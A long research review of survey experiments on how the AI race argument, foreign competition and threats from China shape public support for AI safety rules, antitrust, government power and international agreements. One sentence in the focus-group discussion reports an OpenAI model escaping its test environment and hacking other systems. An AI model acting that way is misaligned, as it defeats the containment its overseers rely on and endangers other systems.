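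Researchers could reduce these numbers by asking about the law at the start as well as the end. People's first answers predict much of their second ones, so adjusting for them removes a lot of noise. This would keep the useful part of the 2023 poll's design and add the comparison group it lacked. People may stick to their first answer, though, so it would help to ask the early question several days before the experiment.

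A third group should read the race argument and then a reply to it, because voters in a real campaign hear from both sides, and an argument that works alone may fail against opposition. The reply should persuade people across the political spectrum. Engagious found that warnings from AI executives were fairly convincing to liberals but not to conservatives. In the next round of focus groups, the firm replaced those warnings with an account of a real incident in which an OpenAI model escaped its test environment and hacked others, and the account had a sizable effect. A version of that story would test the race argument much harder than a vague sentence about risk would. Some of this group should read the reply first, in case the order matters.

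If the race text lowers support by five points and the reply cancels that drop completely, 1,570 people in the third group would be enough to detect the reply's effect. If the reply cancels only half the drop, the study would need four times as many people in each group.

Everyone should then answer the same questions again about a month later, without rereading the texts. Many won't come back, and if half do, a study that began with 1,570 people per group would have 785 left, enough to detect an effect of about seven points but not five. The researchers would have to start with about 3,140 per group, or 9,420 across all three, to detect a five-point effect a month later, even if it hadn't faded at all.

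The questions should cover more than one law. Researchers could ask the same respondents about accident reporting, protection of models against theft, mergers between AI companies and a government-run AI programme. That would show whether the race argument weakens support for oversight in general or shifts it from one kind to another. The researchers should choose one main outcome in advance, because if they measure ten, one is quite likely to look impressive by chance.

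It would also be worth testing whether the race argument changes what people do about a safety law, as well as what they say in a survey. In the economic experiment, almost 43% of respondents said they would sign a petition about AI, but only about 3% of the sample signed one on the website. Researchers could measure action by offering to send a message to each respondent's senator.

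## Does foreign competition make people more tolerant of very large companies?

Foreign competition does seem to make people more tolerant of very large companies, at least while they are taking a survey. In an experiment on antitrust law, which restricts monopolies, price-fixing and some mergers, one sentence about foreign competitors cut the share of Americans who wanted the law strengthened from 59% to 49%. The experiment wasn't about AI, but it is the closest thing to the missing test of the race argument, because the researchers randomly chose who read about foreign rivals and then asked about a law that restrains companies at home.

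### The national-champion argument

Mark Zuckerberg used the national-champion argument to oppose breaking up Facebook. Defenders of the argument point mainly to the cost of research.

In *America Needs Big Tech to Beat Big China* (2024), the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, forcefully defends large American technology companies. It argues that the federal debt rules out subsidies on the Chinese scale, so American companies will have to pay for the research themselves. Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Apple can afford to. According to ITIF, they spent more on research and development than the top 81 Chinese-owned firms combined.

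ITIF also blames past antitrust cases for American decline. In the 1950s the Justice Department forced RCA, then the world's largest consumer electronics company, to give away its patents, and Japanese firms benefited. The department also pressed AT&T to license the transistor cheaply, and Siemens and Ericsson were among the buyers. These cases give good reason not to hand technology to foreign competitors, but they don't show that splitting up a company would help those competitors. The later break-up of AT&T is a more relevant example. ITIF says it led to the decline of Bell Labs, the company's research arm, and let foreign firms dominate telecoms equipment.

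Supporters of antitrust enforcement reply that the government's case against Microsoft made room for companies like Google. ITIF answers that the case ended in 2004 with minor remedies, and that by the end of that year Google had gone public and Facebook existed. But ITIF also says that the government's attempt to break up IBM was enough to make it timid. If so, the Microsoft case may have made Microsoft timid too, years before it ended, and left Google room to grow.

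Some conservatives reject the national-champion argument. In *Big Tech's National Security Red Herring*, a Heritage Foundation report, Ellis and Frederick (2022) argue that American technology giants aren't national champions, because they don't take direction from Washington and many depend on Beijing. Apple assembled nearly all its iPhones in China and moved Chinese users' data to servers there. Google refused to continue a Pentagon AI contract in 2018 while running an AI laboratory in Beijing. Ellis and Frederick also point out that all 12 former security officials who signed a 2021 letter against two antitrust bills had ties to large technology companies.

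They add that a dominant company has less reason to innovate, since a new product may replace sales it already has. Their example is also Bell Labs, where an engineer built a telephone answering machine in the 1930s. AT&T suppressed it for more than 20 years because it feared people would make fewer calls. Both stories about Bell Labs can be true, because a monopoly can use its profits to fund a great laboratory and still suppress some of the laboratory's inventions.

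The strength of the national-champion argument depends on the remedy. The bills that Ellis and Frederick defended would have opened up app stores and stopped platforms from favouring their own products. Those changes were unlikely to end Apple's ability to fund research. Separating an AI developer from the cloud business that pays for its computing power could do much more damage to the developer's ability to fund research.

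*National Security and Competition Policy* (Surnow, 2026) notes that both Republican and Democratic policymakers now discuss antitrust as a national security issue. *National Security Cannot Be an Afterthought in Antitrust Enforcement* (Pearl, 2026) argues that security experts should assess how a case would affect America's lead over China before the government commits to it.

### The antitrust experiment

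Brutger and Pond, in *International economic relations and American support for antitrust policy* (2025), tested how the public responds to such arguments. The two political scientists surveyed Americans online in summer 2020 and kept the 2,843 who passed an attention check. Everyone first read a short description of antitrust law. Most then read one or more of these statements, which the researchers assigned at random:

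- Domestic targeting, the comparison text, said the laws are "frequently enforced against large companies based in the United States".
- American disadvantage added that, according to some people, the laws "reduce American competitiveness by limiting the size of American companies" and so put them at a disadvantage relative to foreign ones.
- National efficiency added that, according to some people, the laws promote competition, "which encourages efficiency in the national economy".
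- Foreign targeting replaced the comparison text and said the laws are "frequently enforced against large companies based in foreign countries".

Respondents then said whether the government should strengthen or weaken its antitrust laws, on a five-point scale from "dramatically weaken" to "dramatically strengthen".

The text about American disadvantage lowered the share of people who wanted stronger laws from 58.7% to 48.5%. If the text had no effect, a drop that large would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. The efficiency text made no difference. Foreign targeting raised support slightly, but the increase could be due to chance.

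The average answer fell from about 3.7 to about 3.5, where 3 is the middle of the scale, so people who had read the American disadvantage text still leaned towards strengthening antitrust law on average. Brutger and Pond asked their question immediately after people read the text, never followed up, and didn't show anyone a reply to it.

In NetChoice's poll, most voters preferred helping technology companies compete with China to regulating those companies. This suggests the same conclusion, but the poll had no comparison group.

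### Is it the foreign rival that matters?

The American disadvantage text says that antitrust law limits the size of American companies and that foreign companies benefit. Either claim could have lowered support.

A companion study, *Partisan preferences for antitrust policy* (Brutger and Pond, 2025), suggests that the first claim may account for much of the American disadvantage text's effect. The study tested other arguments in the same summer, and 59% of its comparison group again wanted stronger laws. Some of the 3,539 people in one experiment read that antitrust laws punish successful companies and could slow their growth. That text didn't mention foreign competitors, yet it lowered support by about nine points, almost as much as the American disadvantage text. Perhaps people dislike holding back a successful company, whether or not its rivals are foreign.

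In 2019 a panel of European economists considered whether Europeans would be better off if regulators let firms merge into "European champions", even if this weakened competition. They then answered the same question on the assumption that China and other countries were creating giant firms of their own. According to Chicago Booth Review, almost half the panel rejected the idea at first, but only about a third rejected it under that assumption. Many of the others became uncertain instead of agreeing.

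The respondents were experts who all answered both questions, and one of them, Olivier Blanchard, commented to the Clark Center, which hosts the poll, that the two questions were "de facto the same". The poll is therefore only weak evidence that foreign rivals matter in themselves, though little other evidence comes from outside the United States. The panel was still unsure in 2026, when the European Union was reviewing its merger rules. In the Clark Center's *European Mergers, European Growth?*, 29% agreed that looser rules would substantially boost European champions, 24% disagreed and 47% were uncertain, weighted by the economists' confidence.

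### Nationalism

Brutger and Pond expected the most nationalistic Americans to react most strongly to both texts about foreign companies. They measured nationalism on a scale from 0 to 1 by asking how superior the United States is to other countries and how many things about America make people ashamed.

They were right about foreign targeting. Without that text, the most nationalistic people supported antitrust law the least, by almost half a point on the five-point scale. Learning that the law often targets foreign companies raised their support by about 0.36 points, closing most of that gap. Among the least nationalistic people, the same text lowered support by about 0.21 points. Brutger and Pond suggest these people may object to biased enforcement or fear that other countries will retaliate. The two reactions partly cancelled out, so the text had little effect on average.

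The evidence for a rise in support among nationalists is stronger than the evidence for a fall among the least nationalistic people. Both figures are the end points of a straight line fitted to everyone's answers. Brutger and Pond's *Supplementary Appendix* (2025) also splits the sample at the middle of the nationalism scale. Support rose by about 0.23 points in the more nationalistic half and fell by only 0.02 in the other half. If there is a backlash, it probably comes from a fairly small group who are ashamed of a lot about their country.

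Brutger and Pond's paper reports no significant average effect of foreign targeting on support, so it doesn't back up the statement in their popular summary that foreign targeting raised support by about ten points on average.

Nationalism made no clear difference to the effect of the American disadvantage text. The estimated drop was larger in the less nationalistic half (about 0.26 points) than in the more nationalistic half (0.12 points), the opposite of the prediction. Brutger and Pond conclude that people at every level of nationalism worry about American firms falling behind. That conclusion is probably too strong, because a drop of 0.12 in a group of that size could easily be due to chance.

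Nationalists' weak reaction is evidence against the explanation that the race argument makes people oppose rules out of loyalty to "our" companies. If it did, the American disadvantage text should have moved nationalists most. The result fits better with the explanation that people learn of a drawback they hadn't considered. Nationalists may have already believed that antitrust law hurts American firms, which would explain why their support was low at the start and changed little.

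The effect did not clearly differ by party either. The text lowered support by about 0.27 points among Republicans and 0.16 among everyone else, but the experiment was too small to tell whether that gap is real.

### What newspapers said about antitrust

People also hear about antitrust from the news, so Brutger and Pond's team read and coded 525 articles published between 1990 and 2021, mostly in large American newspapers. Of these, 57% said that antitrust policy promotes competition, and 20% discussed its international aspects.

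The share of antitrust articles saying that antitrust law can help American firms compete fell from 22% in 1990–94 to 12% in 2017–21, while the share saying that it can hurt them stayed roughly stable. An article about antitrust was therefore less likely to include a reply to the national-champion argument in 2017–21 than in 1990–94.

The decline might be due to chance, since it isn't significant at the usual 5% level (p = 0.087). The team drew its sample from the 1,000 articles that a news database ranked as most relevant, which may differ from what most people read. Coverage of antitrust also grew from 722 stories in 1990 to 13,133 in 2021, so the number of articles arguing that antitrust helps American firms has very likely risen even though their share has fallen.

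The argument that became rarer has some basis in fact. Of the 154 largest criminal fines under the Sherman Act, America's main antitrust law, 141 involved conduct of international scope. Several of the best-known offenders were foreign, such as the Japanese parts makers Yazaki and DENSO, though international conduct doesn't always mean a foreign company. A politician could truthfully cite those cases to persuade nationalists to support antitrust law.

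### What people object to when nobody mentions a rival

A larger and newer experiment, Perez-Truglia and Yusof's *Who Wants to Break Up Big Firms?* (2026), shows what makes Americans want to restrain big companies. It assigned each of 4,016 Americans to one of five real disputes: the government's cases against Google, Meta and the concert company Live Nation, Epic Games' case against Apple, or a class action against the eyewear maker Luxottica. After a short introduction, some people read nothing more, while the rest read about the company's market share, the harm it did to consumers, its unfair treatment of competitors, or a scandal unrelated to competition.

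Learning that a company held between 60% and 84% of its market, depending on the case, did not by itself make people more eager to act against it. Bourne reports in *Ordinary Americans Aren't Hipster Antitrusters* that antitrust experts had predicted market share would matter most by far. The information raised people's estimates of market share by only 6.8 percentage points, so many had presumably already guessed that these companies were dominant.

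Perez-Truglia and Yusof report that information about consumer harm, such as higher prices or worse quality, raised support for the side suing the company by 0.45 standard deviations, enough to move someone from the 50th percentile of the comparison group to about the 67th. It raised support for remedies such as a break-up by 0.28 standard deviations. Information about unfair competition had slightly larger effects (0.48 and 0.33), but only the consumer-harm information still had clear effects on both measures a month later. It also increased support for antitrust enforcement in general.

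This seems to contradict Brutger and Pond, who found that telling people that antitrust law lowers prices made no difference. The most likely explanation is that Brutger and Pond used an abstract sentence about what "some argue", while Perez-Truglia and Yusof described what a familiar company had done to its customers. If concrete facts work better, a text about a specific American company losing a specific market to a Chinese one might shift opinion by more than ten points.

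Bourne, who opposes antitrust laws in principle, takes the results as a sign that the public sensibly distinguishes big companies from harmful ones. He is right about size. Short, Hill and Brown also report, in the appendix to *What Is Ideological Capture and How Do We Measure It?* (2025), that the firms' size didn't influence how the public judged mergers. But the reaction to unfair competition shows that people care about more than prices.

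Most people don't seem to mind a company being very large, so the national-champion argument doesn't have much dislike of size to overcome. Evidence that a company harms its customers would be harder to outweigh, and neither experiment tested whether the argument can do so, because neither presented both to the same person.

### From antitrust to AI developers

These findings are most relevant to AI as evidence of how people respond to the claim that rules on domestic companies help foreign ones. Opponents of a safety-testing law could use the American disadvantage text almost word for word, replacing "limiting the size of American companies" with "delaying American models". If that claim lowers support for antitrust law, it would probably lower support for testing too.

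The effect could be smaller for AI safety rules, because they start with more support than antitrust law and people can easily picture what a dangerous AI system might do. It could also be larger, because a text that named China and mentioned military power would be more alarming than the one Brutger and Pond used. They deliberately named no country, and only five respondents mentioned China when asked what they had been thinking about. The earlier guess that one race message lowers support for AI oversight by two to seven points was also based on messages that mentioned no rival. The antitrust result is a reason to expect a drop near the top of that range, or a little above it, when the message says outright that a rule hurts American companies.

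The result for nationalists suggests that supporters of a testing law could defend it by pointing out that it would also apply to Chinese models sold in the United States. That might win over people who usually dislike regulation, though it could put off some of regulation's strongest supporters.

But the experiments provide little evidence about whether people would accept AI developers with no oversight. Market size and freedom from safety rules are different kinds of power, and someone who stops supporting antitrust law after reading about foreign rivals may still want every powerful model tested.

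Limiting market power can even conflict with making AI safer. In 2026, AI companies asked for an antitrust exemption so they could discuss safety with each other. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse. Even if they are right about the companies' motives, a voter who wants slower and safer AI could reasonably support some exemption, and a pollster would then record that voter as tolerant of monopolies.

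Antitrust in AI also looks different from the cases in these experiments. *AI Antitrust* (Bologa, 2026) reports that American and European regulators are investigating the risk of monopoly in key layers of the technology that AI products depend on. Few voters buy AI chips or rent data centres, so they may never notice a monopoly in those markets.

People in the five-case experiment responded to harm they could recognise, but a dominant AI developer might charge very little and keep improving its product while gaining great influence over the government. When Brutger and Pond told people that antitrust law makes large companies less likely to control government policy, Democrats became more supportive of the law but Republicans did not. Much of the public might therefore tolerate concentrated AI power because it doesn't raise their bills, even if they never hear about competition with China.

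## Does a foreign threat make people accept more government power?

People who feel threatened by terrorism tend to accept more limits on their liberties. Huddy and colleagues (2005) found this among Americans who expected more terrorism. Davis and Silver (2004) found that trust in government affects the relationship. That makes sense, because someone who expects officials to abuse a new power has little reason to grant it, however frightened they are.

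Fear may not be the whole explanation, though. As bin Oslan (2025) explains in *Liberties and Partisanship under Straining US-China Relations*, people with authoritarian leanings see more danger from terrorism and want more restrictions. Some of them would presumably want the restrictions even if they felt less threatened.

Rivalry with China also differs from terrorism as a threat. Terrorists can kill people at home without warning, and it's easy to see how a wiretap might stop them. It's less obvious which new government powers would prevent a Chinese lead in AI, which is also remote from daily life. Public tolerance for security powers can be low even when a law is meant for foreign targets. Demand Progress found that only 12% of voters wanted Congress to renew certain powers under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act without reforms, although the group campaigns on the issue and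 so has an interest in that result.

### A warning about China from three think tanks

In October 2023, bin Oslan showed 3,281 American adults a warning about China. It cited a think tank's claim that the risk of conflict between the United States and China was higher than at any time since the end of the Cold War. It also described China as expanding its military and economic influence, spying on Americans, and able to launch cyberattacks on power grids and gas pipelines. Each participant was randomly told that the think tank was nonpartisan, Democratic-leaning or Republican-leaning.

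Respondents then reacted to six proposals on a seven-point scale, where higher numbers mean more support for the restriction. These are the averages among people who read the nonpartisan version:

| Proposal | Average |
|---|---|
| Elect politicians who would ban certain social media platforms | 4.32 |
| Inspect social media content more often | 4.73 |
| Prosecute Americans who use banned foreign software | 4.30 |
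| Bar citizens with family or business ties to foreign governments from political office | 4.47 |
| Let the president ignore Supreme Court decisions on national security | 3.32 |
| Limit immigration from unfriendly nations such as China | 4.76 |

If the scale ran from 1 to 7, with 4 in the middle, people on average leaned towards every restriction except letting the president ignore the Supreme Court. But the experiment tested whether the messenger's party matters, and everyone in it read the warning, so it can't show whether the threat increased support.

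The researcher expected people to give up more liberty when the warning came from a think tank on their own side. In the sample as a whole, the think tank's party made no significant difference to any answer. Republicans were about 0.4 points less supportive of banning social media platforms when the think tank leaned Democratic than when it was nonpartisan, which roughly fits the prediction. But contrary to the prediction, a Republican-leaning warning made Republicans about 0.3 points less willing to let the president ignore the Supreme Court.

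Joe Biden was president at the time. After seeing the results, bin Oslan suggested that a party label reminds people who holds power, and that they accept restrictions more readily when their own party would impose them. That is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. The article's text says that the parties didn't differ on the Supreme Court question when the think tank was nonpartisan, but its table shows that Republicans were already 0.26 points below Democrats, a statistically significant gap. The Republican label widened that gap to about 0.7 points.

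### Do Americans unite against China?

Some scholars believe that a foreign enemy brings Americans together. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes one version, in which people "rally around the president" in eras of threat. If China had this effect, a president could take new powers over AI with little resistance from the other party.

*Do External Threats Unite or Divide?* (Myrick, 2021) found little support for the idea that foreign threats unite Americans. Threats did little to explain how divided the parties were, and people's reactions reflected domestic politics. One of the paper's three studies was an experiment in which some Americans read a warning about China and others read nothing. *Us And Them* (Schwartz and Tierney, 2025) likewise found that even vivid foreign threats don't reduce polarisation by themselves. Schwartz and Tierney's theory is that Americans rally only when leaders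 of both parties also agree about the danger. A threat may even divide people further. In an experiment that Disabled World describes, Republicans who had read an article about Russia, Iran and China as common enemies became less willing to use information from Democrats.

A foreign threat can increase both parties' support for government action without narrowing the gap between them. That is roughly what happened in an experiment by Yeung and Xu, reported in *Do External Threats Increase Bipartisanship in the United States?* They recruited 4,006 Americans and analysed the 3,334 who identified with or leaned towards a party. A comparison group read nothing. The others read a warning from the Biden administration, the Trump administration or nonpartisan experts that China was building a world-class military, stealing information and using subsidies to help its companies. They then wrote a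 few sentences about it.

The table shows how much the warning raised support for four policies, in points on a five-point scale. Each range covers the three messengers.

| Policy | Republicans | Democrats |
|---|---|---|
| Expand military spending | 0.18 to 0.23 | 0.03 to 0.16 |
| Restrict scientific exchange with China | 0.05 to 0.13 | 0.15 to 0.29 |
| Reduce trade with China, even if consumers pay more | 0.06 to 0.21 | 0.09 to 0.28 |
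| Give financial support to US companies in strategic industries | 0.19 to 0.31 | 0.17 to 0.34 |

Support for subsidising strategic companies rose most consistently, which is fairly good evidence that a warning about China makes Americans keener on national champions. But the effect is small, and the warning had just mentioned Chinese subsidies, which makes American subsidies an obvious response. The question gave energy and telecommunications as examples of strategic industries and didn't mention AI. Someone could also support subsidising a company without wanting the government to control it.

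### Paying to stay ahead

In Taiwan, a threat from China made people more willing to pay for a government restriction on their country's most important industry. *Public Opinion and National Security*, an Oxford dissertation (Singer, 2024), reports a survey experiment with 2,501 people in Taiwan in May and June 2024. Everyone read that Taiwan makes 90% of the world's most advanced computer chips and that many people believe this helps protect it. Some also read that either China or the United States was investing billions of dollars and could overtake Taiwan within five or ten years.

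Singer then asked participants whether they would support restricting chip exports if it raised the cost of living by 10%. About 50% of the comparison group said yes, as did 59% of those who had read about Chinese competition. Reading about American competition made no significant difference, so it mattered that the competitor was an adversary.

This seems to contradict the antitrust experiment, in which a sentence about foreign competitors reduced support for restraining domestic companies. The results probably differ because antitrust law appeared to help foreign companies, while export controls keep technology away from them. A warning about China could therefore raise support for rules against AI theft but lower support for safety tests.

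Acceptance depended more on party than on the warning. Among people in their forties in the comparison group, Singer's model predicts that 69% of voters for the governing Democratic Progressive Party would accept the higher prices, compared with 41% of voters for the Nationalist Party, which has closer cultural and historical ties to China. The warning had a statistically significant effect only among Democratic Progressive Party voters, though the experiment may have had too few opposition voters to detect a similar effect among them.

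Singer calls Taiwan an extreme case. It depends heavily on one chipmaker, TSMC, and many people there see the industry as part of their defence against invasion. Americans have other technological advantages and no invasion to fear, so a similar text would probably have less effect on them. People may also accept a 10% price rise more readily in a survey than at the supermarket.

### Who supports military AI?

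General attitudes to AI predict support for military AI better than foreign policy attitudes do. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) reports a January 2026 survey of 1,000 people in each of nine countries, including the United States, China, Taiwan and Germany. Respondents rated how appropriate they found six military uses of AI, ranging from analysing satellite images to a defence system that destroys enemy units without human intervention. The defence system was the least popular use in every country.

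The researchers also asked about AI's benefits and the use of military force, again on seven-point scales. Other things being equal, people who rated AI's benefits one point higher were 0.45 points more supportive of military AI, and people who were one point more willing to use military force were 0.17 points more supportive.

Fear of a rival seemed to matter even less. People who trusted China, Russia and the United States less were barely more supportive of military AI, and trust in China had no clear relationship with support in any of the nine countries. In Finland, Germany, Italy and Spain, people who distrusted Russia were slightly more supportive. People who thought the international order was failing were less supportive, contrary to what the researchers had expected.

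These are correlations, and the 0.45 may exaggerate the importance of people's everyday experience with AI. One of the four questions about AI's benefits was whether it will help governments plan for the future and manage crises, so a person who agreed had already approved of one kind of government use. Distrusting China is also different from having just heard that China is about to win the AI race, since someone may have distrusted Beijing for decades without connecting that distrust to AI.

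People who saw more risks in AI were slightly more supportive of its military use, an unexpected result that fits the race argument. Jungherr and colleagues suggest that some of them may think their country needs a dangerous technology because its adversaries will have it. But these respondents may simply think AI is powerful, for good and ill, and the survey can't separate the two explanations.

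Worry about enemies doesn't always persuade people. In a survey by CISSM, a research centre at the University of Maryland, Americans considered the argument that giving up lethal autonomous weapons could help enemies who used them. Even so, 74% favoured a treaty banning the weapons, down from 81% in 2024.

### Stopping a company and commanding one

No published survey experiment appears to have tested whether a foreign threat increases support for government control of AI development, such as a government-run AI project, the nationalisation of developers or military access to their models. Several polls have asked about related powers, but without varying the threat.

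Most of the polls on military access concern a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic. In February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Anthropic to give the military broader access to its Claude models or lose a $200 million contract. Anthropic refused to allow their use for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. Amodei said the company "cannot in good conscience accede" to the demand (O'Brien and Toropin, 2026, *Anthropic refuses to bend to Pentagon on AI safeguards as dispute nears deadline*). The Pentagon then designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, and Anthropic sued.

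ITIF's *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026) reports a survey of 1,976 adults during the dispute. Change Research's *Voter Views on AI Companies and Military Use* (2026) reports one of 1,541 registered voters in March. Verasight's *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026) asked 1,690 adults a broader question about government power.

| Government power | Pollster or sponsor | Support | Oppose, or prefer company control |
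|---|---|---|---|
| Block the release of an AI system that poses a risk | Verasight | 81% | 19% |
| Use emergency laws to force AI companies to comply | ITIF | 35% | 45% |
| Require companies to give the military full access | ITIF | 29% | 53% |
| Let the military use important American technology whether or not the company agrees | Change Research | 17% | 42% |

Americans seem willing to let the government stop an AI company from doing something dangerous, and they generally prefer that the government, rather than companies, have authority over safety rules. They are much less willing to let the government order a company to do something. Verasight offered no "unsure" option and mentioned no drawback, which probably inflated the 81%, but that is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

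Only 29% of respondents supported full military access when ITIF asked about it with national security as the reason. In the same survey, 71% agreed that the United States should research AI-controlled weapons to defend against enemies who might use them, but only 21% wanted to develop and deploy them. On surveillance, a central issue in the research on terrorism, 54% called AI-powered mass surveillance too dangerous, while 30% considered it necessary for safety. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, also found that three-quarters of Americans supported limits on AI surveillance and autonomous weapons.

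Views of the dispute depended heavily on party. In Change Research's poll, Democrats sided with Anthropic over Hegseth by 78% to 4%, while Republicans sided with Hegseth by 62% to 14%. ITIF found that Republicans supported emergency laws by 54% to 29% and Democrats opposed them by 57% to 28%. Under Biden, Democrats had been more willing than Republicans to let the president ignore the Supreme Court. The reversal under Trump fits bin Oslan's suggestion that people accept more power for a president of their own party. But Republicans also care more than Democrats about leading in AI, so loyalty to Trump may not be the only reason for their support.

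The Pentagon's supporters have a reasonable argument. The Washington Examiner's *In the Anthropic-Pentagon battle, the real autonomous weapon was PR* argues that a company's terms of service should not "override the lawful missions of the United States military", and that mass surveillance of Americans is already illegal. Voters can remove a president but not Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, so siding with Anthropic means limiting the government's power over AI while accepting a company's. Many people may want neither in charge. When an ITIF survey asked people whom they trusted most with AI decisions, 22% chose an independent scientific or ethics board, 14% chose the military, and 14% chose AI companies.

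These opinions could easily change. In ITIF's survey, 56% of respondents had heard little or nothing about the dispute. When Verasight asked in June whether people trusted the government or Anthropic more to judge a model's safety, 56% said they didn't know enough to have an opinion. ITIF also defends large technology companies, so it had an interest in showing support for their right to set limits.

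### Public ownership

Some AI executives take nationalisation seriously. In June 2026 Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, warned that "the momentum is on the side of people who want to nationalize" the leading laboratories (Fortune, 2026). Fortune links this momentum to layoffs in the technology industry and a shortage of jobs for young software developers. Pollsters do not seem to have published any results on whether Americans think the government should take over an AI developer or run the kind of Manhattan Project that a congressional commission recommended in 2024.

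Partial public ownership is popular, though. Verasight asked about a proposal from Senator Bernie Sanders to make AI companies transfer 50% of their stock to a fund owned by the American public. Support was 64% when the question named Sanders and 69% when it mentioned only "a Senator", a difference small enough to be chance. Verasight didn't specify in the question who would control the fund's shares, which matters because a fund with half a company's stock could either collect dividends or choose the company's management.

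A year earlier, President Trump had announced that the government would take a 10% stake in the chipmaker Intel. In a survey reported by The Washington Times (2025), 62% of respondents said the government should have a stake in companies that are part of national security and receive taxpayer support. Because the question mentioned both security and taxpayer support, respondents may have cared about security or may have wanted something in return for their taxes.

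Distrust of the technology industry probably helps these proposals. In 2019, 58% of voters saw big government as the greater threat to the country's future, and 35% saw big tech that way. By 2026, 52% chose big tech and 47% chose big government, according to Fox News' *Move over Big Brother, voters see Big Tech as greater threat*. Fear of China probably helps the proposals less. In Verasight's survey, 25% of adults were very concerned about the United States falling behind China in AI, while 43% to 51% were very concerned about each of the five other dangers listed, including job losses, cyberattacks and AI that humans can't shut down.

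## Would people accept limits on AI if rival countries were bound too?

Some Americans may oppose AI rules only because China wouldn't have to follow them. They would probably accept limits that applied to both countries. People who dislike regulation itself would probably still object, since a safety test is just as burdensome when Chinese companies have to take it too. Asking people about reciprocal limits is therefore a way to tell the two motives apart.

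Suppose researchers randomly show people one of three versions of the invented testing law (the figures are invented too). In the first, only American developers must submit to testing, and 50% support it. In the second, the law takes effect only once China adopts the same one, and 60% support it. In the third, inspectors from each country can also check the other's laboratories, and 68% support it. The first ten-point rise would come from people who feared the United States would fall behind, and the next eight points from people who had doubted that China would comply.

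The remaining 32% would include people who dislike regulation, but also people who dislike treaties or expect China to deceive inspectors. Some would want America to pull further ahead, and they would reject a limit on American developers no matter how many other countries accepted it. So a person who rejects reciprocal limits may not oppose regulation itself. The increases in support would also be net figures, because a few supporters of the American law might stop supporting it once it became part of an agreement with China.

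### Polls on international agreements

Nobody appears to have published an experiment like this, or a 2025 or 2026 poll asking Americans whether they would accept a slowdown that also bound China. The question has some practical relevance because the US and Chinese governments have announced that they will resume their talks on AI, according to CISS, a research centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing.

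In Politico's September 2026 poll, 63% of respondents saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity. But they were split on whether it was acceptable to slow down and potentially fall behind to reduce that risk, Goddard reports.

A treaty is much more popular. In February 2026, 77% of 2,509 American adults wanted their country to work with others on a treaty to regulate large-scale AI, according to the Program for Public Consultation's *Common Ground 2026* (2026). Support was 82% among Democrats and 78% among Republicans. Reciprocity may not be the reason for the difference, because the treaty question, as the group reports it, mentioned neither China nor any downside, while Politico's respondents had to consider falling behind.

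Comparing the treaty with domestic rules in the same survey is fairer. A government test for AI programs that make important decisions, such as who gets a loan, had 78% support, and a new federal agency to oversee AI had 80%. Among Republicans the figures were 78% and 79%, almost the same as their support for the treaty. If many people opposed domestic rules only because other countries wouldn't be bound by them, the treaty should have been clearly more popular. But few people would worry about China when thinking about loan applications, so the comparison isn't a strong test. The Program for Public Consultation also chose proposals that had already won support from both parties in earlier surveys, so none had much room to do better than the rest.

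Agreements with allies are less popular. In the AI Policy Institute's June 2026 survey, 55% of likely voters supported coordinating with allies on AI standards and 26% opposed it, while 71% supported mandatory safety testing before release. Worry about China could explain the lower support, since an agreement among allies wouldn't hold China back. But support was also only 55% among Democrats, who care less than Republicans about leading in AI, so respondents may instead have found the proposal vague compared with a safety test.

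The closest poll on a US–China agreement is older and covers only weapons. Corvino and Li (2024), in *Survey*, cite a 2023 poll by the AI Policy Institute in which 59% of American voters supported an agreement with China to ban AI in drone warfare and 20% didn't. In another of the institute's polls that autumn, 71% of adults disapproved of Nvidia selling high-performance chips to China. Many people evidently want to make a deal with China and also to deny it the technology.

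More recent polls on trade show a similar pattern. Montanaro (2026), in *As Trump goes to China, what do Americans say about tariffs*, reports that Americans largely see China as an economic rival seeking global dominance, but want to keep a strong trading relationship with it. Before the Beijing summit that May, American Compass found that 66% wanted Trump to seek a deal for more economic cooperation, while 12% wanted a hard line. Even the 39% it classed as "China hawks", who see China as a rival or adversary and oppose both Chinese investment and chip exports to China, preferred a deal by 55% to 24%. However, the Chicago Council on Global Affairs (2025) found that while a majority of Americans favoured cooperation and engagement with China, Republicans remained focused on limiting its rise. People who support a trade deal may also not support limits on AI, because a deal could make goods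 cheaper, whereas limits would require both countries to give something up.

### The seven-country experiment

The best evidence on international rules comes from the conjoint experiment in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*. In December 2025 the researchers surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States, with at least 2,000 in each country. Respondents compared pairs of proposals for regulating AI, chose the one they preferred and rated both. The proposals varied at random in three ways:

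- The purpose was either to strengthen "people's safety against AI harms" or to strengthen technological innovation.
- Either government authorities or technology firms would develop the rules.
- The rules would apply at either the national or the international level.

Each participant judged nine pairs, three each about AI in the workplace, policing and warfare. Before each set of three, they read about the benefits and risks of AI in that area, with similar space given to both. This made people less likely to choose safety just because they could picture an accident more easily than an innovation.

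People chose proposals for safety 12 percentage points more often than proposals for innovation. This gap was about four times as large as their preference for government over firms, or for international over national rules. The table shows how the countries differed. The second column gives average agreement that AI requires regulation, on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Country | AI requires regulation | Safety or innovation | Government or firms | National or international |
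|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 5.59 | Leans towards safety | Government | National |
| United Kingdom | 5.54 | Safety | Government | International |
| United States | 5.40 | Safety | Government | No clear preference |
| Germany | 5.30 | Safety | Government | International |
| Brazil | 5.28 | Safety | Firms, slightly | International |
| South Africa | 5.07 | Safety | No clear preference | International |
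| India | 4.77 | Safety, modestly | No clear preference | International |

In China, the preference for safety was small enough that it could be due to chance (p = 0.072). The researchers' supplement indicates that India's result was also just short of statistical significance. Both results were significant when the researchers did not weight the answers to match each country's population, so the preference is probably real but weaker in China and India than in Britain, Germany or the United States.

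China and the United States, the two leading AI powers, were the only two of the seven countries that didn't favour international rules. The researchers compare this with trade and environmental politics, where people's preferences reflect their country's competitive position. That may be right, and it's what we would expect from the race argument, but two countries out of seven are weak evidence of a pattern. Both are also large, powerful states used to writing their own rules, and their citizens might want the same for AI even if neither country had any AI companies.

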